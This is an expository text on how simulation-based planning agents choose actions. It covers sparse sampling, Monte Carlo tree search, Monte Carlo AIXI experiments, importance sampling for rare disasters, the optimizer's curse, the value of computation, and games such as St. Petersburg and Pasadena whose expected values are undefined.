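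But a planner that can only call a simulator cannot avoid exponential growth in every case. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree in which every step is a choice between left and right, and only one endpoint, picked at random, has a reward. Nothing along the way indicates which endpoint it is, so the planner has to search them, which takes a number of calls proportional to 2^H for a tree of H steps. With 44 steps there are about 18 trillion endpoints.

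Giving the agent a written description of the world instead of a simulator doesn't remove the difficulty. Littman and colleagues report that, for compactly described problems, deciding whether any plan reaches a goal with a given probability is EXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. If the plan must be reasonably short, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for PSPACE-complete problems either.

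An agent can consider only a limited family of policies, such as those of the form "turn back if the chance of rain goes above x". Kearns, Mansour and Ng prove in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* that a finite amount of simulated data can then be enough to find a policy that is nearly the best in the family, even if the world is infinitely large and the agent observes only part of it. This works well if the family contains a good policy, which the theorem cannot guarantee.

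### How discounting sets the horizon

A discount factor lets an agent stop looking ahead without ignoring much. If each step's reward is at most 1, all the rewards after step H add up to at most

$$\gamma^H + \gamma^{H+1} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

If the reward at each step is at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the largest possible total is 10. An agent that stops simulating after 44 steps ignores at most 1% of that total, because 0.9^44 is just below 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has to simulate 459 steps to reach the same 1% limit.

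A horizon of 44 is far too long for a full sparse tree. With two actions and ten samples of each, the tree would have about 10^57 branches, and the proof uses far more than ten samples. For two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a loss of at most 0.1, the theorem's formulas give a tree 101 levels deep with a width of about 8.6 trillion. Much smaller numbers may also be sufficient, but the theorem is clearly better read as a proof that the number of states needn't matter than as a recipe.

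A smaller discount factor reduces the computation needed for planning, but it also changes the agent's utilities. An agent with a factor of 0.9 values a reward 44 steps away at less than a hundredth of the same reward now. If its user cares equally about both, the agent has the wrong utilities, and running more rollouts won't correct them.

A better way to shorten the search is to replace the zeros at the end of the tree with estimates of what those situations are worth. Discounting shrinks any error in the estimates as it passes up the tree. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten steps, an error of 1 at the bottom contributes at most 0.35 at the top. Chess programs have long done something similar when they stop searching and evaluate the position.

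### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling runs as many simulations for hopeless actions as for promising ones, whereas Monte Carlo tree search runs more for the promising ones. According to *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024), the name comes from Coulom, whose method drew on an earlier adaptive sampling scheme. Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced the best-known version, UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*.

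UCT runs one rollout at a time from the present situation and remembers what happened. Whenever a rollout reaches a situation that earlier ones have visited, the agent gives each action a score:

$$\text{average result so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

The agent scores each action by adding √(2 ln N / n) to the action's average result, where N is the number of visits to the situation and n is the number of times the agent has tried the action there. It simulates the action with the highest score, continues to the end of the rollout, and updates the averages along the path. Suppose that in 100 visits it has tried action A 90 times, with an average of 0.6, and action B 10 times, with an average of 0.4. The scores are 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 for A and 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36 for B, so it tries B again. When time runs out, it chooses the action with the best average among those it can take immediately.

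The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. It is large enough that the true value of a little-tried action is unlikely to exceed its score, and it grows slowly while the agent tries other actions, so no action is ever dropped for good. In tests on random game trees with two moves at each turn and up to 20 turns, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that the number of rollouts UCT needed grew roughly as 2^(D/2) with the depth D, while the number of paths grows as 2^D. Plain rollouts with random moves settled at a substantial error rate because they averaged over replies that no sensible player would make.

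Kocsis and Szepesvári also tried to prove that UCT's chance of picking the wrong first action shrinks to zero as rollouts increase. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) found a gap in the proof in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The proof assumes that the results of rollouts through a given situation cluster tightly around their average, as independent draws do. But those results depend on choices further down the tree, which the search is still revising based on earlier rollouts. The proof therefore fails, though this doesn't show that UCT settles on the wrong action.

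Shah and colleagues repaired the result with a larger bonus, proportional to N^(1/4)/n^(1/2). The sampling error then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rollouts, as it does for a single choice. Their analysis assumes that actions have predictable results, as *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) adapts the larger bonus to random results, and *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves convergence for random results with a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles.

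Convergence can still take extremely long. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a chain of decisions in which the agent can stop or continue. With ten steps, stopping immediately gives a reward of 0.9, stopping one step later gives 0.8, and so on down to 0, but continuing all ten times gives 1. Building a bridge is somewhat similar, because each span adds to the loss until the last one makes the bridge usable. Every rollout that continues for a while and then stops makes continuing look worse, so the agent rarely continues, even though it must do so ten times in a row to discover the reward of 1.

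Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, calculate how long this takes. For ordinary UCT, the number of rollouts before the first success is at least a tower of exponentials (e to the power of e to the power of e, and so on) whose height grows with the length of the chain. The larger bonus is safer, but by their formula a chain of 32 steps still needs at least 2^1024 rollouts, even though the whole tree has only 2^32 paths (about four billion), few enough for a computer to list. Shah and colleagues use the same bonus, apart from a constant factor, so a good rate of convergence is little help in predicting when the convergence will start to be useful.

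The rule in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, has the same weakness if its neural network gives no guidance about which action is better. With typical settings, a 20-step chain takes at least 2^256 rollouts.

Coquelin and Munos make the bonus large enough to be safe in every tree by increasing it exponentially with the number of steps remaining. The search then divides its early rollouts almost evenly. If every path on the left gave a reward of 0 and every path on the right gave 1, it would keep sampling the left for a time that grows exponentially with depth, whereas UCT would almost immediately shift most of its rollouts to the right.

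The choice of planner depends on what the agent can assume about its problem. UCT works well where a few rollouts give a fair idea of a whole branch, which seems common enough in Go. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that worst-case results do not explain why UCT succeeds there with so few rollouts. A uniform search is safer where the best plan may be surrounded by bad alternatives, but it is practical only over short horizons.

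### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues' approximation of AIXI was an early test of this kind of search on problems whose rules the agent didn't know. The agent learned a simulator from experience by mixing many simple models that predict the next observation from recent ones, and it planned with a version of UCT. While learning, it ran 500 simulations per move, with horizons of 2 to 12 steps.

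The agent came close to the best possible play on eight small problems. The table shows how many simulations and how much time per move this took for six of them. The last two columns compare the agent's average reward per step using tree search with its average using plain rollouts, in which every action after the first is random.

| Problem | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Tree search | Plain rollouts |
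|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The tree made little difference in most of these problems. The exception is extended tiger, where a tiger is behind one door and a pot of gold is behind another. The agent starts in a chair and can listen for the tiger only while seated. Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the correct door 85% of the time. The agent must stand up before it can open a door, which gives 30 for the gold or −100 for the tiger. After the agent stands up, plain rollouts choose actions at random, so they often open a random door, which gives −35 on average. Standing up therefore looks like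 a mistake even after careful listening. The score of −0.97 is about what an agent would get by listening forever.

The largest test was a version of the arcade game Pacman in which the agent didn't know the maze. It could see only the walls next to it and whatever lay in a straight line, and it could smell nearby food. The game has about 10^60 underlying states. With 500 simulations per move and a horizon of four steps, the agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are harmless, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. The short horizon may partly explain the erratic behavior, because nearly all four-step futures look the same in an empty corridor. The agent's scores rose with both more experience and more simulations.

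These results date from 2010 and 2011 and are modest by later standards, but they support the theory on one point, that 500 simulations can be useful in a world of 10^60 states. An agent can still run too few simulations. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) gave a similar agent a perfect model of a 10 × 10 grid with a single source of reward, but the agent never found the reward when it ran very few simulations per move.

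Later planners improved on this agent mainly by bringing more knowledge to the search. AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest actions and to estimate the value of the situations where the search stops, then trains the network on the search results. Shah and colleagues prove that repeating this cycle leads to nearly correct values when a simpler learning method replaces the network. MuZero, a successor, also learns the model it plans with, as the 2011 agent did.

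*Blazing the trails before beating the path* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2016) describes a planner called TrailBlazer that keeps upper and lower limits on the value of each action and discards an action once its upper limit falls below another's lower limit. It estimates each value in the search tree only as precisely as the level above can use. In favourable problems, for example where the best action is always clearly better than the second best, it needs about 1/ε² samples for an error of ε. This is the same rate as for estimating the value of a single option by averaging samples, and it holds even with infinitely many possible next states.

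*Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (Jonsson, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) criticizes TrailBlazer for making a huge number of nested calls even on small problems. It proposes MDP-GapE, a planner that runs ordinary rollouts and stops when the lower limit on the leading action's value is within ε of the upper limit on every other action's value, so it finishes early when the decision is easy. MDP-GapE worked well in the paper's experiments. The guaranteed upper bound on the number of simulations it needs still grows exponentially with the horizon, as the hidden-reward example shows it must in the worst case.

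### Outcomes too rare to appear

An event with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 rollouts. The agent would need about three million rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 1,000 rollouts contain no disaster, the agent can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of disaster is below about 0.3%.

This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality. If utilities run from 0 to 1, an event with a probability of one in a million can change an option's expected utility by at most a millionth, so missing it hardly matters when the agent accepts an error of 0.05. Missing it matters when the event is a disaster so bad that the utilities of all other outcomes fall within a tiny part of the scale.

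Suppose an option gains 1 unit of utility but has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million. Its expected utility is about 1 − 10 = −9, so the agent should prefer doing nothing, which is worth 0. If the agent estimates the option's value from a batch of 1,000 rollouts, about 999 out of 1,000 such batches will contain no loss, and the option will seem to be worth exactly 1. In the remaining batch, it will seem to be worth about −10,000. The estimates average about −9 over many batches, but no single batch gives an estimate close to that.

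Three million rollouts would give the agent a 95% chance of choosing correctly here, since one loss is enough to show that the option is bad. Hoeffding's formula gives about eleven trillion, because it depends only on the range of utilities and not on how rarely the extreme one occurs.

Importance sampling is the standard remedy. The agent simulates a modified world in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the change by weighting each rollout. If p(o) is an outcome's probability in the original simulator and q(o) is its probability in the modified one, then

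$$\sum_o p(o)\,U(o) = \sum_o q(o)\,\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}\,U(o)$$

so the agent can draw from q and multiply each utility by p(o)/q(o). In the example, it could make the loss happen half the time. Each rollout with a loss then gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths, and each of the others gets a weight of almost exactly 2. About 500 of 1,000 rollouts will contain the loss, and the estimated cost of the disaster will be 10, give or take about 0.3. A thousand rollouts now do better than three million did before.

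To use importance sampling, the agent must be able to change the probabilities inside its simulator and calculate how much more or less likely each rollout has become. It can't do this if the simulator is a sealed program that only returns samples. The modified simulator must also leave some chance of every outcome that matters in the original, or the estimate will omit that outcome without any warning.

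Long horizons cause another problem, because the weights of successive steps multiply. Suppose that each step's weight is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. After 44 steps, the average square of the product is about 18,000. A few rollouts then dominate the total, and the estimate can be as unreliable as one from about 1/18,000 as many unweighted rollouts.

The most important limitation of importance sampling is that someone has to know which event to make more common. An engineer who suspects that a bridge may fail in high winds can simulate more high winds. If the real danger is a resonance that nobody has thought of, those simulations may never reveal it. And if the simulator gives the failure a probability of one in a million when the true probability is one in ten thousand, importance sampling will precisely estimate an expected loss that is a hundred times too small.

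## Why the option that comes out best looks better than it is

Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and an agent's estimates of them are unbiased (right on average), with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, it will on average expect about 1.54 and get 0. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. It comes from choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates, and it occurs even when each estimate is unbiased.

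Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and the winner's true value is no higher than that option's true value. The agent therefore overestimates the winner by at least as much as it overestimates the truly best option. Its overestimate of the truly best option averages 0, so its overestimate of the winner averages at least 0, and more than 0 whenever the agent has some chance of picking the wrong option.

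The overestimate grows with the number of options. If the options are all equally good, it averages 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and about 3.24 for a thousand. It shrinks if the options differ in true value, because the agent then picks the best one more often. The table shows this for three options with equal gaps between their true values.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
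|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which fixed an error in the simulation. The original paper gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for a gap of 1, so the effect fades more slowly than the original results suggested.

Overestimating the winner does no harm if the agent would have picked the same option anyway, but it can make the agent reject a better option whose value it knows. Suppose the agent can take a sure 1 instead of any of the ten worthless options. At least one of the ten estimates will be above 1 about 82% of the time, and the agent will then give up the sure 1 for an option worth nothing.

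Many rollouts make this part of the problem small. If ten equally good options have utilities between 0 and 1 and each gets the 1,199 rollouts that Hoeffding's inequality required, the winner's average is too high by at most about 0.02. The agent can also test every option against the same chance events, such as the same simulated weather. A lucky run of weather then raises all the estimates together and gives no option an unfair lead. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of shared errors with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the agent overestimates the winner 75% of the time, but if they always match, only 50%.

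### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose the true values of options like these are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and that the estimate v of an option has an error variance of σ². The average true value of an option with that estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(v - m)$$

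The correction moves estimates towards m, and it moves less reliable estimates a larger fraction of the way. If all the errors have the same variance, the order of the options stays the same. Otherwise the winner can change. Suppose that m is 5, τ² is 4, and the result of a single rollout has a variance of 48. Option A averages 10 over 4 rollouts, so its error variance is 48/4 = 12. Option B averages 8 over 48 rollouts, so its error variance is 1. The corrected values are 5 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.25 for A and 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4 for B, so the agent should choose B.

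Picking the highest corrected value causes no disappointment on average, because each corrected value is the average of what the option could be worth, given all the estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through Smith and Winkler's argument, adds a proof that the correction leads to choices that are at least as good on average as those made without it.

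Both results assume that the agent's prior beliefs are right. If the agent thinks that options differ more than they do, it corrects too little. Ben-Haim asks where the agent is supposed to get the probabilities, which is a fair question when the kind of choice is new. The estimates themselves provide some evidence. The estimates for the ten worthless options would have a variance of about 1, which is what error alone would produce, so the agent could infer that the options hardly differ and move all ten estimates most of the way to their average.

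An easier remedy, which needs no prior, is for the agent to choose an option using one batch of rollouts and then run a fresh batch of that option to estimate its value. The new average is unbiased because it wasn't used to make the choice. If the agent then chooses again using the new average alone, the same problem returns.

Planning several steps ahead repeats the problem at every simulated choice, because the agent takes the highest estimate each time. Suppose each choice is between two equally good actions, and the estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Taking the higher estimate overstates the value of the situation by about 0.056 on average. Over ten steps without discounting, the overestimate grows to about 0.56. Averaging over more next situations doesn't remove this bias, because the values being averaged are all biased upward. *Crossvalidation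 and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes the same bias in Q-learning, a method by which programs learn the values of actions from experience. Hado van Hasselt's variant, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates from different data and uses one to pick the best next action and the other to value it.

### Errors in the simulator

Fresh rollouts correct only for sampling error, not for a faulty simulator like the walker's weather model. Suppose the simulator's own error about an option has variance b², and single rollouts have variance s². After n rollouts the total error variance is

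$$\sigma^2 = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

With b = 1 and s = 10, the total is 2 after 100 rollouts and 1.01 after 10,000. More rollouts can't bring it below 1. If the simulator's errors about ten equally good options are independent, the agent will still overestimate the option it ranks highest by about 1.54, even after infinitely many rollouts.

An error that is the same for every option is less dangerous, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) call this error systematic bias and distinguish it from the effect of selection. If every estimate is 0.5 too high on average, an agent choosing among ten equally good options overestimates the one it picks by 2.04, of which 1.54 comes from selection.

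Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also applied the distinction between systematic bias and selection to 5,610 highway contracts that California's Department of Transportation awarded between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest bidder. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion and the final costs to $27.65 billion. They estimate that systematic bias explains about 24% of the $2.77 billion overrun and selection explains the rest, though the split depends on their statistical model. Some of the errors that help a bid win are probably deliberate, because a contractor who expects a job to need more asphalt than planned can charge more for asphalt and less for everything else.

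An agent that checks its simulator against experience can easily confuse systematic bias with the effect of choosing the highest estimate, because it sees real results only for the options it took. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated 100 choices in which every estimate had an upward bias of 0.2. The chosen options fell short of their estimates by 0.45 on average. Ordinary regression on the chosen options alone attributed all of this shortfall to systematic bias, while a method that also used the estimates of the rejected options put the bias at 0.22. An agent should therefore keep its estimates for the options it rejects, or it may conclude that an unbiased simulator is too optimistic.

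### Long rollouts and thorough searches

Small errors in a simulator add up over a rollout. Suppose that at each step the simulator draws from the true distribution with probability 0.99 and from a wrong one otherwise. After 44 steps, about 36% of rollouts contain at least one wrong draw, and everything after that draw may describe a situation that would never have happened. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in an option's value can reach about 0.8 out of a possible 10 with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 50 out of a possible 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. These are worst cases, in which one wrong draw spoils every later reward, but they show why looking further ahead requires a better simulator as well as more rollouts.

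An error can also grow even if the simulator makes no further mistakes. If a simulated robot starts 1 centimetre from its true position and the gap widens by 10% at each step, the gap is 66 centimetres after 44 steps. An agent with a poor simulator may do better with a short horizon, even if it cares about the distant future, because the later parts of its rollouts contain so little useful information.

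Searching over many plans selects for those the simulator overestimates. If a million plans are all worth 0 and the simulator's errors about them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking plan will seem to be worth about 4.9. Real plans share steps and therefore share errors, so the overestimate will usually be smaller. But a simulator can also have a few very large errors, and a more thorough search is more likely to find them. Suppose a delivery robot's map shows a doorway where there is really a wall. A robot that wandered at random would seldom head for that spot, but a planner that compares every route will choose it whenever it seems to offer a shortcut.

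The opposite mistake does less harm. If the map shows a wall where there is a doorway, the robot only takes a longer route, but it may do so forever because it has no reason to visit the wall and discover the mistake. A robot that drives up to the false doorway learns about the mistake at once. Acting on a simulator therefore tends to correct errors that make options look better than they are, but not those that make them look worse.

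The correction formula still works for simulator error if the agent includes b² in σ². The agent should use a larger b for plans that lead into situations it has rarely met, since its simulator is probably least accurate there. It will then prefer such a plan only if the plan looks much better than a familiar one.

### When to stop simulating

In 1967 Savage pointed out that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should, according to expected utility theory, calculate that digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. The theory treats thinking as free. Around 1990 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a way to include its cost, which treats each computation as an action with an expected utility of its own. If $m_a$ is the agent's current estimate of option a and $m'_a$ is its estimate after computation c, the value of the computation is

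$$VOC(c) = E\left[\max_a m'_a\right] - \max_a m_a - \text{cost}(c)$$

Suppose option A is worth 6 for certain and option B is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8. The agent would choose A, since B averages 5. If it could find out what B is worth, it would switch to B half the time and get 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 on average. Finding out is therefore worth 1, and the agent should do it if doing so uses up less value than that. If B were equally likely to be worth 4.5 or 5.5, finding out would be worth nothing, because the agent would choose A either way.

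Learning B's value removes the same amount of uncertainty in both cases, so an agent that tries to learn as much as possible will waste effort. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that choosing computations by the information they provide can yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. Maximizing information and maximizing value are the same goal if the agent's task is to state probabilities and it is penalized logarithmically for giving a low probability to what turns out to be true, but they differ when it has to choose an option.

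The formula resembles the optimizer's curse, because the highest estimate tends to rise as the agent runs more computations. But if the agent uses corrected estimates, the rise is a real gain, because the options it switches to are, on average, as good as it estimates.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) applies this theory to rollouts. In one of its examples, option A succeeds half the time, and option B succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Suppose success is worth 1 and each rollout of B reduces the payoff by 0.005. Without rollouts, the agent's expected payoff is 0.5. One rollout raises this to about 0.528 before that reduction, because B looks better than A if the rollout succeeds.

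An agent that looks one computation ahead stops after that success, because another success would confirm the choice of B and a failure would only bring the two options level again. But two failures in a row would make A the better choice, and they are likely enough to justify going on. With this penalty per rollout, the best rule is to continue until B's successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 rollouts on average and leaves the agent with 0.532 after penalties, compared with 0.523 for the agent that stops after one. Hay and colleagues prove in general that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best rule does too, so the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late.

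They also prove that the best rule uses, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, knowing B's success rate would be worth 1/12, so the average is at most about 17 rollouts. If B's successes and failures keep cancelling out, the agent can reasonably continue for much longer, even after it has spent more than the decision is worth, because it can't recover the money already spent.

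The theory shows that the bonus in UCT, the tree search that spends most of its rollouts on promising actions, is poorly suited to simulation. The bonus comes from problems in which every trial has real consequences, as when a gambler chooses between slot machines. Simulating a bad move has no worse consequences than simulating a good one, so Hay and colleagues argue that UCT is too reluctant to examine actions that look poor. UCT also has no rule for when to stop. The rules Hay and colleagues developed did better than the slot-machine rule on simple choices and in Go.

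A score that rates each option without regard to the others cannot always identify the best one to simulate next. In another of their examples, option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and learning the value of either reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If these are the only good options, learning about option 1 gives an expected net gain of 0.05, while learning about option 2 gives a net loss of 0.2. If the agent also has a third option worth exactly 1, learning about option 2 gives an expected net gain of 0.175 and is the better choice.

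### When one sample is enough

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked how many samples an agent should take when it faces many similar choices and samples take time. In their basic case, one of two actions is correct, and the agent takes the action that most of its samples favor. They assume that the better action's probability of being correct is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. An agent that knew this probability would be right 75% of the time. An agent that guesses is right 50% of the time. One sample raises this to about 67%, and three raise it to only 70%.

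Extra samples soon take more time than they are worth. If a correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, one sample per decision is best unless acting takes more than about ten times as long as sampling. Even if acting takes a hundred times as long, nine samples are enough. If wrong choices lose nothing and a sample takes as long as an action, the agent shouldn't sample at all. At one second per action or sample and $1 per correct choice, it could make 100 guesses in 100 seconds and earn $50. With one sample per choice, it would have time for only 50 choices and earn about $33.

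Vul and colleagues suggest that this is why people often seem to decide from one or a few imagined cases. The result still holds when the agent can stop as soon as the samples clearly favor one action, but it depends on payoffs in which every mistake is equally bad and a quick mistake leaves more time for other choices. One sample is a poor basis for deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, since the patient makes that choice once and the outcome that matters most is probably too rare to appear.

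An agent can also simulate options before it has to choose, when it has more time. Icard and colleagues compared five ways of doing this with 10, 25 and 100 possible actions. Their agents learned mostly from simulated trials, with a real action every fifth trial. Agents that concentrated on actions they already thought good generally did better than agents that picked at random or tried to learn as much as possible. This makes sense given the optimizer's curse, because the highest estimates are the most likely to be too high and are the ones the agent is about to act on. The agent that did best in almost every setting used a bonus like UCT's to favor actions that were either promising or little tried.

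Favoring good actions worked badly when nearly all of the 25 actions were poor and a few were excellent. The agent would find a fairly good action and keep simulating it, while an agent that surveyed all 25 eventually found the best. Favoring good actions also lost its advantage if the agent could weigh about ten of the 25 carefully when choosing, except where good actions were very rare.

### Deciding how long to think

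Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. If the agent should first check whether this second computation is worth doing, it seems to need a further check, and so on without end. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement, who can also choose how to think about saving, how to choose a way of thinking about it, and so on. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin sets out to explain what makes it rational to stop at some finite point, as people do every day.

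One reply is to follow the regress all the way. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, proves that continuing it past every finite level yields a single problem containing all the agent's options as the agent perceives them, including every way of improving its perceptions. The agent then picks the option it perceives as best. A theory of limited agents can therefore assume optimal choice without contradicting itself, but this result is much less useful as advice. Thorstad objects that real agents don't face such problems, since each new level takes more effort to think about and soon adds very little.

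Russell and Subramanian give a more practical reply in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They ask which program would do best on the agent's hardware, given the situations it is likely to meet, rather than which computations are best for each decision. The best program may use a crude stopping rule, because a better rule would take too long to run. The regress remains, since the designer still has to decide how long to look for a good program. But the designer does this only once, and the program may then make millions of decisions.

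An agent can also learn such a rule from practice. *Learning to Select Computations* describes a method that estimates the value of a computation as somewhere between its one-step value, which is usually too low, and the value of perfect information, which is an upper limit. The agent does the computation-heavy learning in advance, so it needs only a quick estimate when it has to decide.

A good rule for when to stop will still produce some bad choices. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Trusting quick answers may be a sensible policy for someone with many questions to answer. Thorstad thinks we should be able to call that policy rational and this answer irrational, and he criticises theories that judge an action only by the procedure that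 produced it. Similarly, an agent that follows a good rule and stops after one rollout may still choose an option it would have rejected after a second.

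## Outcomes whose average does not exist

More rollouts help an agent only if the option has an expected utility to estimate. If an option has infinitely many outcomes, with utilities u₁, u₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its expected utility exists when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} p_i\,|u_i| < \infty$$

A series that meets this condition converges absolutely, which means that its total stays finite even if every negative term is made positive. Its terms have the same total in any order. Expected utility needs this because a prospect is only a collection of outcomes with probabilities, in no particular order, so a total that depends on how the outcomes are ordered isn't a fact about the prospect.

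An option can have a finite average payoff even if its payoffs have no upper limit. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays 1.5^n if the first heads comes on toss n. The chance of that is 1/2^n, so each n adds 0.75^n to the average, which comes to 3.

### Three coin-tossing games

In the St. Petersburg game the payoff is 2^n, which grows exactly as fast as the probabilities shrink:

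$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 8 + \cdots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots$$

The sum grows without bound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the game to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. His cousin Daniel argued in 1738 that the utility of money grows only as the logarithm of the amount, which makes the expected utility of the money prizes finite. The problem returns if the prizes are worth 2^n units of utility. All payoffs below are utilities.

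A version of the game that ends without a prize after ten tails is worth 10, and one that ends after twenty is worth 20. The full game is better than every shortened version, so the philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover argue that it is worth any finite price. But three out of four plays pay 4 or less, and every play pays less than the game is supposed to be worth.

*Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) introduced the Pasadena game, which has a worse problem. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even. The Altadena game adds 1 to every payoff.

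| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| St. Petersburg | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Pasadena | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
| Altadena | 3 | −1 | 11/3 | −3 | 37/5 |

Multiplying Pasadena's payoffs by their probabilities gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which in this order converges to ln 2, or about 0.69. But the wins alone (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so the series does not converge absolutely. If we put two losses after each win, we get

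$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{4} + \left(\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{6}\right) - \tfrac{1}{8} + \cdots = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{6} - \tfrac{1}{8} + \cdots = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$$

The same terms now total about 0.35. We can also reorder them to total 2. The first eight wins add up to 2.02, and subtracting the first loss leaves 1.52. The next 13 wins bring the sum back above 2, and then we subtract the second loss, and so on. The terms shrink towards 0, so the sum converges to 2. Bernhard Riemann proved that this works for any target whenever a series converges but does not converge absolutely.

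Nover and Hájek imagine writing each payoff on a card, dropping the cards, and picking them up in a different order. The game is the same as before, so its value should be too. Baker (2007) replies in *Putting Expectations In Order* that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order, and that the order of the tosses is the obvious one to use. But the same prospect can arise without any tosses. A player could throw a dart at random at a line, winning 2 if it hits the first half, losing 2 if it hits the next quarter, and so on, and then no outcome would come before any other in time. Baker also describes a game that has no average whatever order is fixed, a St. Petersburg game in which wins alternate with losses. The terms are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, so the sum switches between 1 and 0 forever.

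Altadena is plainly better than Pasadena, since it pays 1 more however the coin lands. But neither game has an expected utility, so comparing expected utilities cannot show this. The axioms that justify averaging don't require an agent to prefer Altadena either. Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, cites a proof by Terrence Fine that any value for Pasadena is consistent with a standard set of these axioms, so an agent could satisfy them and still prefer Pasadena.

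The philosopher Mark Colyvan suggests averaging the difference between two options' payoffs. The Altadena game always pays 1 more than the Pasadena game, so an agent that simulates both on the same coin tosses can rank them after a single rollout. The method also works when the better option does worse in some outcomes. If a game pays 1 more than the St. Petersburg game, except that it pays 1 less when the first heads comes on toss 100, the average difference is still almost exactly 1.

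The method fails when the difference in payoffs has no average. Suppose one game adds a free round of St. Petersburg if the first heads comes on toss 2, and another adds it if the first heads comes on toss 3. The first bonus is twice as likely, but the average difference is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The method also cannot determine whether Pasadena is better than a sure 1, because the difference is Pasadena with every payoff lowered by 1, which still has no average.

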